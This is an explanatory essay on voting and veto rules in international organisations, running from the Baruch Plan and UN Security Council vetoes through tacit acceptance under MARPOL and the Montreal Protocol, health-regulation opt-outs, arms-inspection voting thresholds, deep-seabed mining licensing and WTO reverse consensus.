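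The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto action against itself. Russia did so in February 2022, when eleven members supported a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to close this gap for atomic weapons in 1946. That January, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to control them. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Commission reported to the Council, so any permanent member could veto its recommendations.

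The American proposal began with a report by a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity and development agency. The group's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work. If governments could run their own uranium enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the uranium.

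The report instead proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Governments could still do safer work under licence, but any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would still need time to make bombs, and the other governments would be warned.

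President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch thought the treaty also needed penalties. On 14 June 1946 he proposed swift and certain punishment for violations such as making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He told the Commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working.

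Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's addition. Acheson thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier. Baruch reasonably answered that a treaty without penalties would give other countries little protection. If the veto remained, a permanent member could break the treaty and then block the response.

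Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its monopoly on the bomb while the Soviet Union opened its territory to the authority. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing, and the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb. The Soviet government also had good reason to fear majority votes, since Poland was its only dependable ally on the Commission.

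The two sides moved closer on inspection. Late in 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work. But the Soviet Union still wanted the Security Council to decide on punishment, with the veto intact. On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution there approving the Commission's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

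The veto clause was probably one of several reasons for the failure. The Soviet Union also objected to international ownership and to the order of the steps, and either objection might have been enough on its own. But the clause made agreement harder because it asked a government that expected to be outvoted to give up its main protection. The United States could not impose the change by winning a vote, since amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members.

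### Which organisations choose which rule

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% of the organisations started with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted voting. The table shows how much some features of an organisation raise the predicted chance that it has a particular rule, with other features held constant.

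| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Deals with economics, but is not a bank, fund or commodity organisation | Unanimity | 36 |
| Is a bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| Regulates a single commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | 30 |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 |

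Organisations with more founding members are also less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation with none of these features, the predicted chance of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founders, 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty. Hooghe and Marks found a similar pattern in their 72 organisations, where small groups of states usually let every member keep a veto. Half of the organisations that Blake and Payton studied had fewer than ten founders, so the large bodies that attract most attention are unusual.

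Blake and Payton attribute the results to what the founders needed most. Governments want control when security or the economy is at stake, so they insist on unanimity. A bank needs rich members and a commodity organisation needs large producers or consumers, so these states can demand extra votes as a condition of joining.

The members' political systems seem to matter less. The founders' average level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2024) likewise notes that earlier studies found little support for the common belief that democracies and autocracies design organisations differently.

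States that can be outvoted often get another form of protection, the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where decisions did not require unanimity. They describe the right to leave as insurance for weak states, which cannot be sure that the organisation's later policies will suit them.

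Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations and asked them to rate their own organisation. Forethought reports that delegates to organisations with consensus rules tended to rate them as worse at solving problems. Regional organisations and those with independent secretariats got better ratings.

These correlations do not show what would happen if an organisation changed its rule. Governments that disagree sharply are more likely to insist on a veto, and they would also find problems harder to solve under any rule. The survey measures delegates' opinions, and delegates may call an organisation ineffective because it did not do what their government wanted.

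Founders also choose the members and the voting rule together. When several bauxite-producing countries set up the International Bauxite Association, Australia was the only developed country among them and expected to lose majority votes. The others accepted unanimity to get it to join. Australia's bargaining power explains this choice better than a preference for unanimity, although in the data the case looks like a commodity organisation with that preference. The data also leave out organisations that were never created because their founders could not agree on a voting rule.

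Blake and Payton's figures cover only the main decision-making body's rule for ordinary policy, so they miss special majorities such as the IMF's 85%. They record the rule at founding, although voting rules rarely change afterwards. Blake and Payton could not find the rules of about a fifth of the organisations, and organisations with major powers or an economic purpose are somewhat overrepresented among those whose rules they found.

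### When nobody votes

Many organisations rarely vote. Gould (2016) describes consensus as increasingly common in international organisations and discusses six competing explanations for its spread. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, whereas strict unanimity would require its vote in favour.

If an organisation can fall back on a vote, consensus may hide the fact that one side would have lost, as it can in the EU's Council. Directors on the IMF's executive board usually decide without voting, but they know who has enough votes to win. Blake and Payton mention that the Inter-American Development Bank, which also decides mostly by consensus, has withdrawn loan proposals that would have failed in a vote.

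In its early years, Intelsat made most decisions unanimously, although the United States had a majority of the votes. The Americans may have avoided outvoting other governments because they needed their cooperation. Foreign countries had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and a government that had lost a vote could have made this difficult. A majority has a reason to compromise if it needs the minority to carry out its decisions.

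Consensus can also protect governments from their own voters, because there is no recorded vote to show who gave way. Gould argues that democratic governments value this opacity because it lets them make international bargains in secret.

Consensus gives every member a real veto when the members cannot resort to a vote. In March 2011 France wanted to keep political control of the military campaign in Libya outside NATO, which makes its decisions by consensus. Turkey wanted NATO to take control so that it could restrain France. According to Blake and Payton, Turkey blocked NATO's planning for the operation until the dispute was settled. NATO took command of the whole campaign at the end of the month, which gave Turkey a say over each later decision.

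## Rules that change unless states object

After states vote to change a treaty rule, each government often still has to ratify the change, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A state that does nothing stays under the old rule. This protects states from changes they dislike, but it also lets inattentive governments delay changes that nobody opposes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) mostly avoids ratification for technical rules because of these delays.

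Under several treaties, an adopted change now takes effect unless states act to stop it. The powers of an unwilling state vary greatly among these treaties. In shipping, it can exempt itself and, if enough other states also object, stop the change for everyone. In public health, it can only exempt itself. Under the ozone treaty, it can do neither once the vote is over.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

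The IMO's main treaty on pollution is the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL. Its articles contain general obligations, and its annexes contain technical rules on matters such as oil, garbage and exhaust gases. The parties normally amend an annex by tacit acceptance, which means a change binds them unless enough of them object by a deadline.

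The IMO must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before a committee considers it. The committee can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions. The committee then sets a deadline for objections, at least ten months after adoption. If too few parties object to block the amendment, it takes effect six months after the deadline, so at least 16 months pass between adoption and entry into force.

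An amendment fails for everyone if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ship volume. If the objectors reach neither threshold, the amendment takes effect but does not bind them. A party can also declare in advance that an amendment will need its express approval. If it then stays silent, the amendment does not bind it but can still bind the others.

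The tonnage test gives a few small countries a lot of influence, because many shipowners register their ships abroad. ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have 46.5% of the world fleet by deadweight, the weight that ships can carry. If their share of gross tonnage is similar, they need only one more country with a medium-sized fleet to stop any amendment.

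The committee can also require explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. The amendment then takes effect only after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, have accepted it, and it binds only those that have. Annex VI, which covers air pollution, has 108 parties according to the IMO, so 36 of them can block an amendment under tacit acceptance by objecting, while under explicit acceptance 37 can block it by doing nothing.

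The two numbers are almost the same, but under tacit acceptance opponents must each send a formal objection in time, while under explicit acceptance 72 supporters must complete their procedures at home. The tonnage requirement could be even harder to meet. The parties to Annex VI have a little over 97% of world tonnage, but the 105 parties other than the three big registries have only about 50.5%. If those three never accepted an amendment, almost every other party with a sizeable fleet would have to accept it.

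Most amendments cause no such trouble. The committee set a deadline of 1 February 2005 for objections to one change to the rules on garbage. The IMO received no blocking objection, and the change took effect that August, as *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records. BIMCO, an international shipowners' association, says in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that shipowners also like the procedure because it tells them when a new rule will start.

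New annexes and changes to MARPOL's articles still need explicit acceptance. An amendment to an existing annex must relate to that annex's substance, which is meant to stop a majority from using the faster tacit procedure to add something entirely new.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) obliges its parties to phase out listed chemicals on a timetable. Under Article 2(9), they can tighten the timetable by a decision called an adjustment, based on regular scientific and technical assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort.

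An adjustment needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice, and it binds them all, even those that voted against it. A party can withdraw from the whole treaty, but only after it has been bound for four years, and withdrawal takes another year.

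Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, which developing countries could supply alone, but at least 21 developed countries must also agree. Twenty developed countries can block it, although they are 13% of the voters. Requiring a separate majority among developing countries has no effect in this example, since any 100 votes must include at least 60 of theirs, which is already a majority. That requirement mattered more in the treaty's early years, when many developing countries had not yet joined.

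The original rule gave industrial countries a collective veto that developing countries lacked. It required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and these had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, most of which industrial countries used. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 (text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme) replaced the consumption test with the two majorities. China and India, which were then outside the treaty, joined over the next two years.

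In practice, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. One reason is that each side knows the other can block, so neither gains much by calling a vote it would lose. Another is that a party without an opt-out can resist only by ignoring the decision or leaving. If the others outvoted a large producer, it might do either, and its factories would go on making the chemicals.

Money and flexible deadlines have made consensus easier to reach. In 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and foams. Developing countries agreed to end most use by 2030 instead of 2040. In return, developed countries accepted an earlier deadline of their own and promised to cover the agreed extra costs through the treaty's Multilateral Fund. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged governments from holding out for more, but this is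 hard to show because nobody has tested it.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments, which included ending the use of CFCs in developed countries by 1996, bound all parties from September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment, which added HCFCs and other chemicals, took effect in June 1994 for the countries that had ratified it.

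The difference can be much longer than nine months for an individual state. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, chemicals that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The phase-down required an amendment, which took effect in 2019 but which the United States did not ratify until 2022. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have given up their individual vetoes over how fast they must act on a listed chemical, but each keeps an assent right over new obligations for chemicals not yet on the list.

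### Opting out of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what their 196 state parties must do about diseases that could cross borders, such as reporting serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's assembly of member states can amend the regulations by a simple majority, although it usually seeks consensus.

Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. A state can also reject only part of the text by making a reservation. Other states can challenge a reservation, but they cannot overrule a complete rejection. A rejection does not stop amendments from taking effect for other states, regardless of how large the rejecting state is or how many others join it.

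In 2022, the assembly cut the time governments have to reject an amendment from 18 months to 10, and the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they kept the longer periods. A government that needs time to consult its parliament can reject an amendment and withdraw the rejection later.

On 1 June 2024 the assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus, after negotiations that included the Biden administration. The amendments created a new highest level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations. They also required each government to name a national authority for this work and set up a mechanism to help find money for poorer countries. The WHO notified governments on 19 September, which gave them until 19 July 2025 to object.

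On 18 July, one day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States, now under a new government, rejected the amendments. They objected to the WHO's wider role and argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty. Kennedy also claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns, but the WHO's recommendations under the Regulations remain non-binding.

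The amendments took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025, while the earlier version of the Regulations continued to apply to the United States. Several other governments, including Italy's, also rejected them. The American rejection left a large country outside the new arrangements for cooperation and finance, but it did not delay the new alert level or remove any other country's duties. The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, which probably reduced the available money more than the rejection did.

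Rubio and Kennedy said that if the United States had not rejected the amendments, they would have bound it even after it left the WHO. The ten-month period gave a new administration time to refuse a text that its predecessor had helped negotiate. If the election had come a year later, the deadline would have passed before the new administration took office.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The hardest test of tacit acceptance so far has been the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping. It would limit how much ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage can emit per unit of fuel energy, and tighten the limit every year. Ships that exceed the limit would have to buy or use credits, and some of the money would go into a new IMO fund. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* estimates the income at $10–15 billion a year.

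In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. The committee planned to adopt the draft in October as an amendment to Annex VI, which would have allowed it to take effect in 2027 by tacit acceptance.

The United States spent the following months trying to stop this. Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that governments supporting the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for ships' crews. They also threatened sanctions on individual foreign officials.

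The United States had opted out of the health amendments, but it did not plan simply to do the same here, and an opt-out would have protected it from much less than it wanted to avoid. Most of the ships that carry American trade are registered in other countries, so an American opt-out would not have covered them. MARPOL also requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own, and it treats a state that rejects an amendment as a non-party for that amendment. Even American ships could therefore have faced the new rules in foreign ports.

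At the October meeting, opponents proposed explicit acceptance. This alone could have defeated the framework, because its text set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to start in January 2028. BIMCO feared that some requirements might apply retroactively if ratification took too long.

The committee was close to voting on the procedure when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. That makes 127 states, more than the 108 parties to Annex VI, so other IMO members must also have taken part. Only parties could have voted on adoption itself, which would have needed a two-thirds majority.

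ENGINE lists 15 countries that had voted for the draft in April but supported the delay in October, including China, India and Panama. Another ten, including Greece and Japan, switched from supporting the draft to abstaining. The American threats probably changed some votes, but they cannot easily explain all of them. BIMCO points out that support had been fairly weak even in April, when many states with strong views abstained. Some governments may also have wanted more time without wanting to abandon the plan.

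The committee was still divided when it met in spring 2026. *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* (Schandert, 2026) reports that 55 countries spoke in favour of the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it. According to ENGINE, the United States, which had asked the IMO to drop the framework, again called for explicit acceptance of any amendment to Annex VI, and Russia agreed. The committee also adopted new limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, a routine amendment that the October adjournment had delayed.

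A working group in November ended without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that compulsory payments did not belong in Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If they were right, supporters might need a new annex, which requires explicit acceptance. BIMCO reports that the IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include the payments if the parties chose to.

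When the committee met again at the end of the month, it approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026). This text reopens the emission targets and would let companies comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The committee did not resume the adjourned session, so it did not vote on adoption. During the week, the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major flag states that supporting the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars", according to Reuters' *US warns major shipping nations over carbon tax proposal, FT reports*.

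Governments could still adopt the original framework, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers this increasingly unlikely. The rules are now due to take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Part of the delay is procedural, because the IMO must circulate any substantial change for six months before adopting it, as its secretary-general explains in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). If governments agreed on a text at their next talks in April 2027, they could adopt it that October, and the 16-month tacit acceptance period would end in February 2029.

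The opponents have achieved all this without using their right to object after adoption. Tacit acceptance reverses the default only once a committee has adopted a rule. Before that, delay still favours the states that want no rule, and a simple majority was enough to secure a delay.

### Speed, coverage and the cost of objecting

| | MARPOL annexes | Montreal adjustments | Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
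| Votes needed to adopt a change | Two thirds of the parties voting | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities among developing and developed countries | Simple majority |
| Shortest usual time to take effect | 16 months after adoption | 6 months after official notice | 12 months after official notice |
| States that must comply | All except those that opt out | All | All except those that reject it |
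| Can objections after adoption stop it for everyone? | Yes, from a third of the parties or half of world tonnage | No | No |

The Montreal Protocol has the fastest procedure and the widest coverage, but it requires states to give up the most control. They have accepted this for a narrow range of decisions about chemicals they had already agreed to phase out, and poorer countries receive money to comply. It would be much harder to get states to agree to such a rule for decisions whose subject and cost they could not foresee.

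A state that objects to the Health Regulations loses little, because the duties fall mainly on each government in its own territory and no other country can carry them out on its behalf. The burden falls on other states, which may get less information or help from the objector. In shipping, the objector bears more of the burden, because foreign ports can apply the rule to its ships. An opt-out is therefore most useful when a state can keep the regulated activity at home rather than depend on access to other countries.

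The opt-out also affects how hard states fight a rule before it is adopted, because governments that can easily exempt themselves have less reason to stop everyone else. The United States let the health amendments go ahead without it, but threatened other governments over the shipping framework. The two cases also differ in how much money was at stake, so the opt-out is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

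A formal objection is also politically difficult because it puts a government on record against the majority. This normally helps rules pass by tacit acceptance, since a government that only mildly dislikes a rule may not bother to object. American pressure worked in the opposite direction by giving governments a reason to withhold support.

### Whether silence is consent

Critics of tacit acceptance argue that a state's silence does not show that it agrees. A small government may have only a handful of officials to follow dozens of technical committees, so it may miss the deadline or never see the amendment. A parliament that approved the original treaty may have no say over later amendments. In the EU, silence also lets the Commission's delegated acts take effect, but member governments have large permanent staffs in Brussels to follow them.

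MARPOL's voting rule strengthens this criticism. Because only votes for and against count, 40 parties can adopt an amendment to Annex VI if 20 oppose it and the remaining 48 abstain or stay away. The amendment then binds all 108 unless they object, even though only 37% voted for it.

The usual defence of binding states that don't object is that they consented to this procedure when they joined the treaty, so they needn't be asked again about each change. They also know the deadline and can object by sending a letter. International law allows this, since the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states express consent by any means they have agreed on.

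This reply is convincing for the rules on garbage but less so for the Net-Zero Framework. States that joined Annex VI agreed to tacit updates of rules on air pollution, and few could have expected these to include a charge raising billions of dollars a year. The limit on what an annex amendment may contain should protect them from such surprises, but the parties decide whether an amendment stays within it. A state that loses that argument can still opt out, though the opt-out may be of limited value.

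The reply must be different for the Montreal Protocol, because an adjustment does not rely on silence and can bind a state that voted against it. Such a state has consented only to the procedure. This is easier to defend than it would be for a treaty that settled contested questions by majority vote, because adjustments are narrow in scope and are usually adopted by consensus.

Requiring explicit acceptance would stop silence from counting as consent, but it would treat a government that never gets round to ratifying as if it had refused, although its silence is no better evidence of opposition than of support. For Annex VI, it would also let the three largest registries hold up almost any rule without saying they opposed it. A longer deadline, with help for governments that lack the staff to assess an amendment, would deal more directly with states that stay silent because they have not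 had time to decide.

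## Permission and inspection: who needs the votes

Joint bodies also decide individual cases, such as whether to inspect a factory or license a mine. Silence can decide these cases too. Suppose that twelve of the thirty states in the earlier example want to inspect a plant in the large state, eight object and ten take no side. The inspection will not happen if sixteen votes are needed to start it, but it will go ahead if sixteen votes are needed to stop it.

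### Two rules for starting an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The procedure is in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, but three quarters of all its members must agree to do so within 12 hours.

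Stopping a challenge inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means at least 31 states. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, opponents still need 31 votes from the remaining 39 members, so nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the opposite rule. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) gives an Executive Council 96 hours to decide on a request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. The Council would have 51 members, so 22 could block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If the accuser and the accused were both members, 20 others would be enough. The seats are divided among six regions, none with more than ten. Supporters would need votes from at least four regions, while members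 from three could be enough to block an inspection.

Diplomats call the chemical weapons procedure a red light and the test-ban procedure a green light. The test-ban treaty requires a green light only to start an inspection, and later decisions have different defaults.

| Decision during a test-ban inspection | If the Council does not act | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | No inspection | 30 |
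| Continue after the first progress report | It continues | 26 |
| Drill for evidence | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 |
| End it early, as the inspectors recommend | It ends | 34 |

Suppose 24 members favour an inspection, 15 oppose it and 12 abstain. The Council would not start the inspection, because that requires 30 votes in favour. If the inspection were already under way, the Council would let it continue after the progress report, since only 15 members would vote to stop it, but would still not let the inspectors drill. A government that fears an inspection therefore has its best chance of blocking it in the first four days, when the Council decides whether to start.

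There are reasons to make a test-ban inspection harder to start than a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. It can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 130 days, while a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. Speed also matters more with chemical weapons, because a government can move them overnight, whereas an underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and may release radioactive gases for weeks. Bargaining also shaped the voting rule. Several Western governments wanted test-ban inspections to go ahead unless members voted to stop them, as with chemical weapons. China wanted each inspection to need approval by a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 votes. The negotiators settled on requiring 30 votes for approval.

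No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The inspection power in the test-ban treaty is not yet available, because the treaty takes effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Each of the 44 can therefore block the whole inspection system by not ratifying.

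The disuse of challenge inspections is harder to explain, because a government needs hardly any allies to get one. But it does have to publicly accuse another state. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused state can claim that they cleared it. It may also retaliate by demanding access to the accuser's military sites.

Governments have had opportunities to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria a week after a suspected chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one instead. Inspectors did go to Douma, but on a fact-finding mission that Syria had accepted. Such missions are available without a formal accusation of a breach, which is probably another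 reason why challenge inspections have gone unused.

Some officials and analysts have warned that a power nobody uses will stop deterring anyone. But the power may also have deterred some violations that would have led to a request, and the lack of requests fits both views. At least in this case, the hard part has been finding one government willing to make a request, and a more permissive voting rule would not change that.

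### Licences for the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats as the common heritage of mankind. The Authority has 172 members, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. A company must find a member state to sponsor it and then submit a "plan of work", which becomes a contract if the Authority approves it. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but none for commercial mining.

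The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, assesses each plan and decides by a simple majority of those voting whether to recommend it. The plan then goes to the Council, which has 36 member states. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), which revised the mining part of the convention, sets the voting rules. A plan the Commission has recommended counts as approved unless the Council rejects it within a set period, normally 60 days.

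The Council can reject a recommended plan only if two thirds of the members voting agree, including a majority in each of four groups called chambers. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and large exporters that mine the same minerals on land. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber. The developed states among those 24 vote but belong to no chamber.

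If all 36 states vote, rejecting a recommended plan takes at least 24 votes, but even 34 may not be enough. Two members of a four-member chamber can block the rejection, because the other two are not a majority of that chamber.

If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it under its ordinary rule for important decisions. That rule requires support from two thirds of the members voting and no majority against the plan in any chamber. Three members of a four-member chamber can therefore block a plan that the other 33 states support.

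| With all 36 Council members voting | Commission recommends the plan | Commission does not recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council makes no decision | Approved, normally after 60 days | Not approved |
| Fewest states that can stop the plan | 24, with a majority in every chamber | 3, from one four-member chamber |
| Fewest states that can ensure approval | 2, from one four-member chamber | 24, with no chamber opposed |

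A single vote in the Commission can therefore decide which side needs 24 votes in the Council. The experts hold most of the power over an individual licence, and a government that wants to stop one has to persuade them first. Companies value this arrangement because they may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on exploration before they apply to mine. The original 1982 text protected companies even more, because rejecting a recommended plan required a consensus of the Council members other than the sponsor.

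The rules on how companies may mine are much easier to block, because the Council must adopt them by consensus. Members have negotiated for over a decade without finishing them. According to Swissinfo, the annual session in July 2026 ended without agreement, and more than 45 states, about a quarter of the membership, now support a moratorium on mining. Any one of those states could block the rules if it sits on the Council.

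The 1994 agreement includes a safeguard against using this veto to prevent mining altogether. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan under whatever provisional rules and general principles exist. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Council had not finished the rules when the two years ended in July 2023.

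Governments disagree about what would happen if a company now applied. Some think the clause obliges the Council to approve the application. Others point to the word "consider" and argue that the Council could still refuse. In 2023 the Council stated that commercial mining should not begin without the rules. The disagreement matters to opponents of mining because, under the two-thirds rule, they would need a very large majority to reject an application that the Commission recommended. If they blocked the rules, mining might therefore go ahead with few rules to control it. No company has yet tested this, partly because The Metals Company found another regulator.

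### The seat the United States did not take

The United States had rejected the 1982 convention because of its mining provisions, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. The 1994 agreement was meant to bring them in. It reserves one of the four large-consumer seats for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, if that state wants it. That state is the United States, and the seat remains reserved for it even if another economy becomes larger.

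With this seat, the United States and one other member of its chamber could have kept a recommended plan from being rejected. With two allies there, it could have blocked most other important decisions. It would also have had a seat on the finance committee as one of the five largest contributors to the budget. That committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Council can make decisions that affect the budget only on the committee's recommendation, so the United States could have vetoed those decisions alone.

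*United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (U.S. Senate, 1994) records that the United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994 and that the president sent it to the Senate that October. The Senate never approved it. The country's provisional membership of the Authority ended in 1998.

Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out of the Authority because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. I find this unconvincing. American negotiators were satisfied with the agreement's terms, which included chambers and a guaranteed seat. The government signed it, and later presidents of both parties asked the Senate to approve it, but too few senators supported it.

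The United States regards mining the international seabed as a freedom of the high seas, and a 1980 law lets the government license American companies to do it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences, and The Metals Company applied within days. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, began to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company's new application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, compared with 25,000 in its first.

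NOAA has not yet issued a licence or permit to the company. In May 2026 it certified an application to explore another area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Certification means only that the application meets the legal requirements and that an environmental review can begin, although the headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) calls it an approved licence. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application. The company hopes for a mining permit by late 2027.

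Opponents have no votes in this procedure. They can comment, and NOAA said it delayed its decision from October because it had to review more than 1,600 comments. They can also sue, as two conservation groups did in September, alleging that NOAA had certified an exploration application without publishing the documents the public needed to assess it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Other governments would have had 35 of the 36 votes in the Authority's Council, but their only formal part in the American decision is the chance to comment.

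They have looked for other ways to respond. The Authority's members were due to discuss in July whether to ask an international tribunal for an opinion on mining by non-members, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The proposal seems to have made little progress. The environmental group WWF told Swissinfo that, apart from the budget, the members' only important decision was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

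An opinion would not bind the United States, but it could worry the company's partners. The Metals Company relies on Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, for its mining ship, and Switzerland is a member of the Authority. The convention obliges members not to recognise mining rights claimed outside it, so they may be able to make the minerals hard to ship or sell, though they cannot stop the United States from issuing the permit.

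### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

Before 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute between governments became binding only if all members agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule. Its members now adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days, and a ruling on appeal within 30 days, unless they decide by consensus not to. The winning government can prevent that consensus by objecting, and members have never rejected a ruling in this way.

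The same rule covers earlier and later steps. Members set up a panel to hear a complaint by the second time the complaint comes before them, unless they decide by consensus not to. If the loser does not comply, members authorise the winner to retaliate with tariffs and similar measures, unless they decide by consensus to refuse.

Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body still needed a consensus in favour, so all WTO members had to agree to each one. The body has seven seats with four-year terms, and each appeal needs three judges. The United States objected to a reappointment in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and the body could no longer take new cases.

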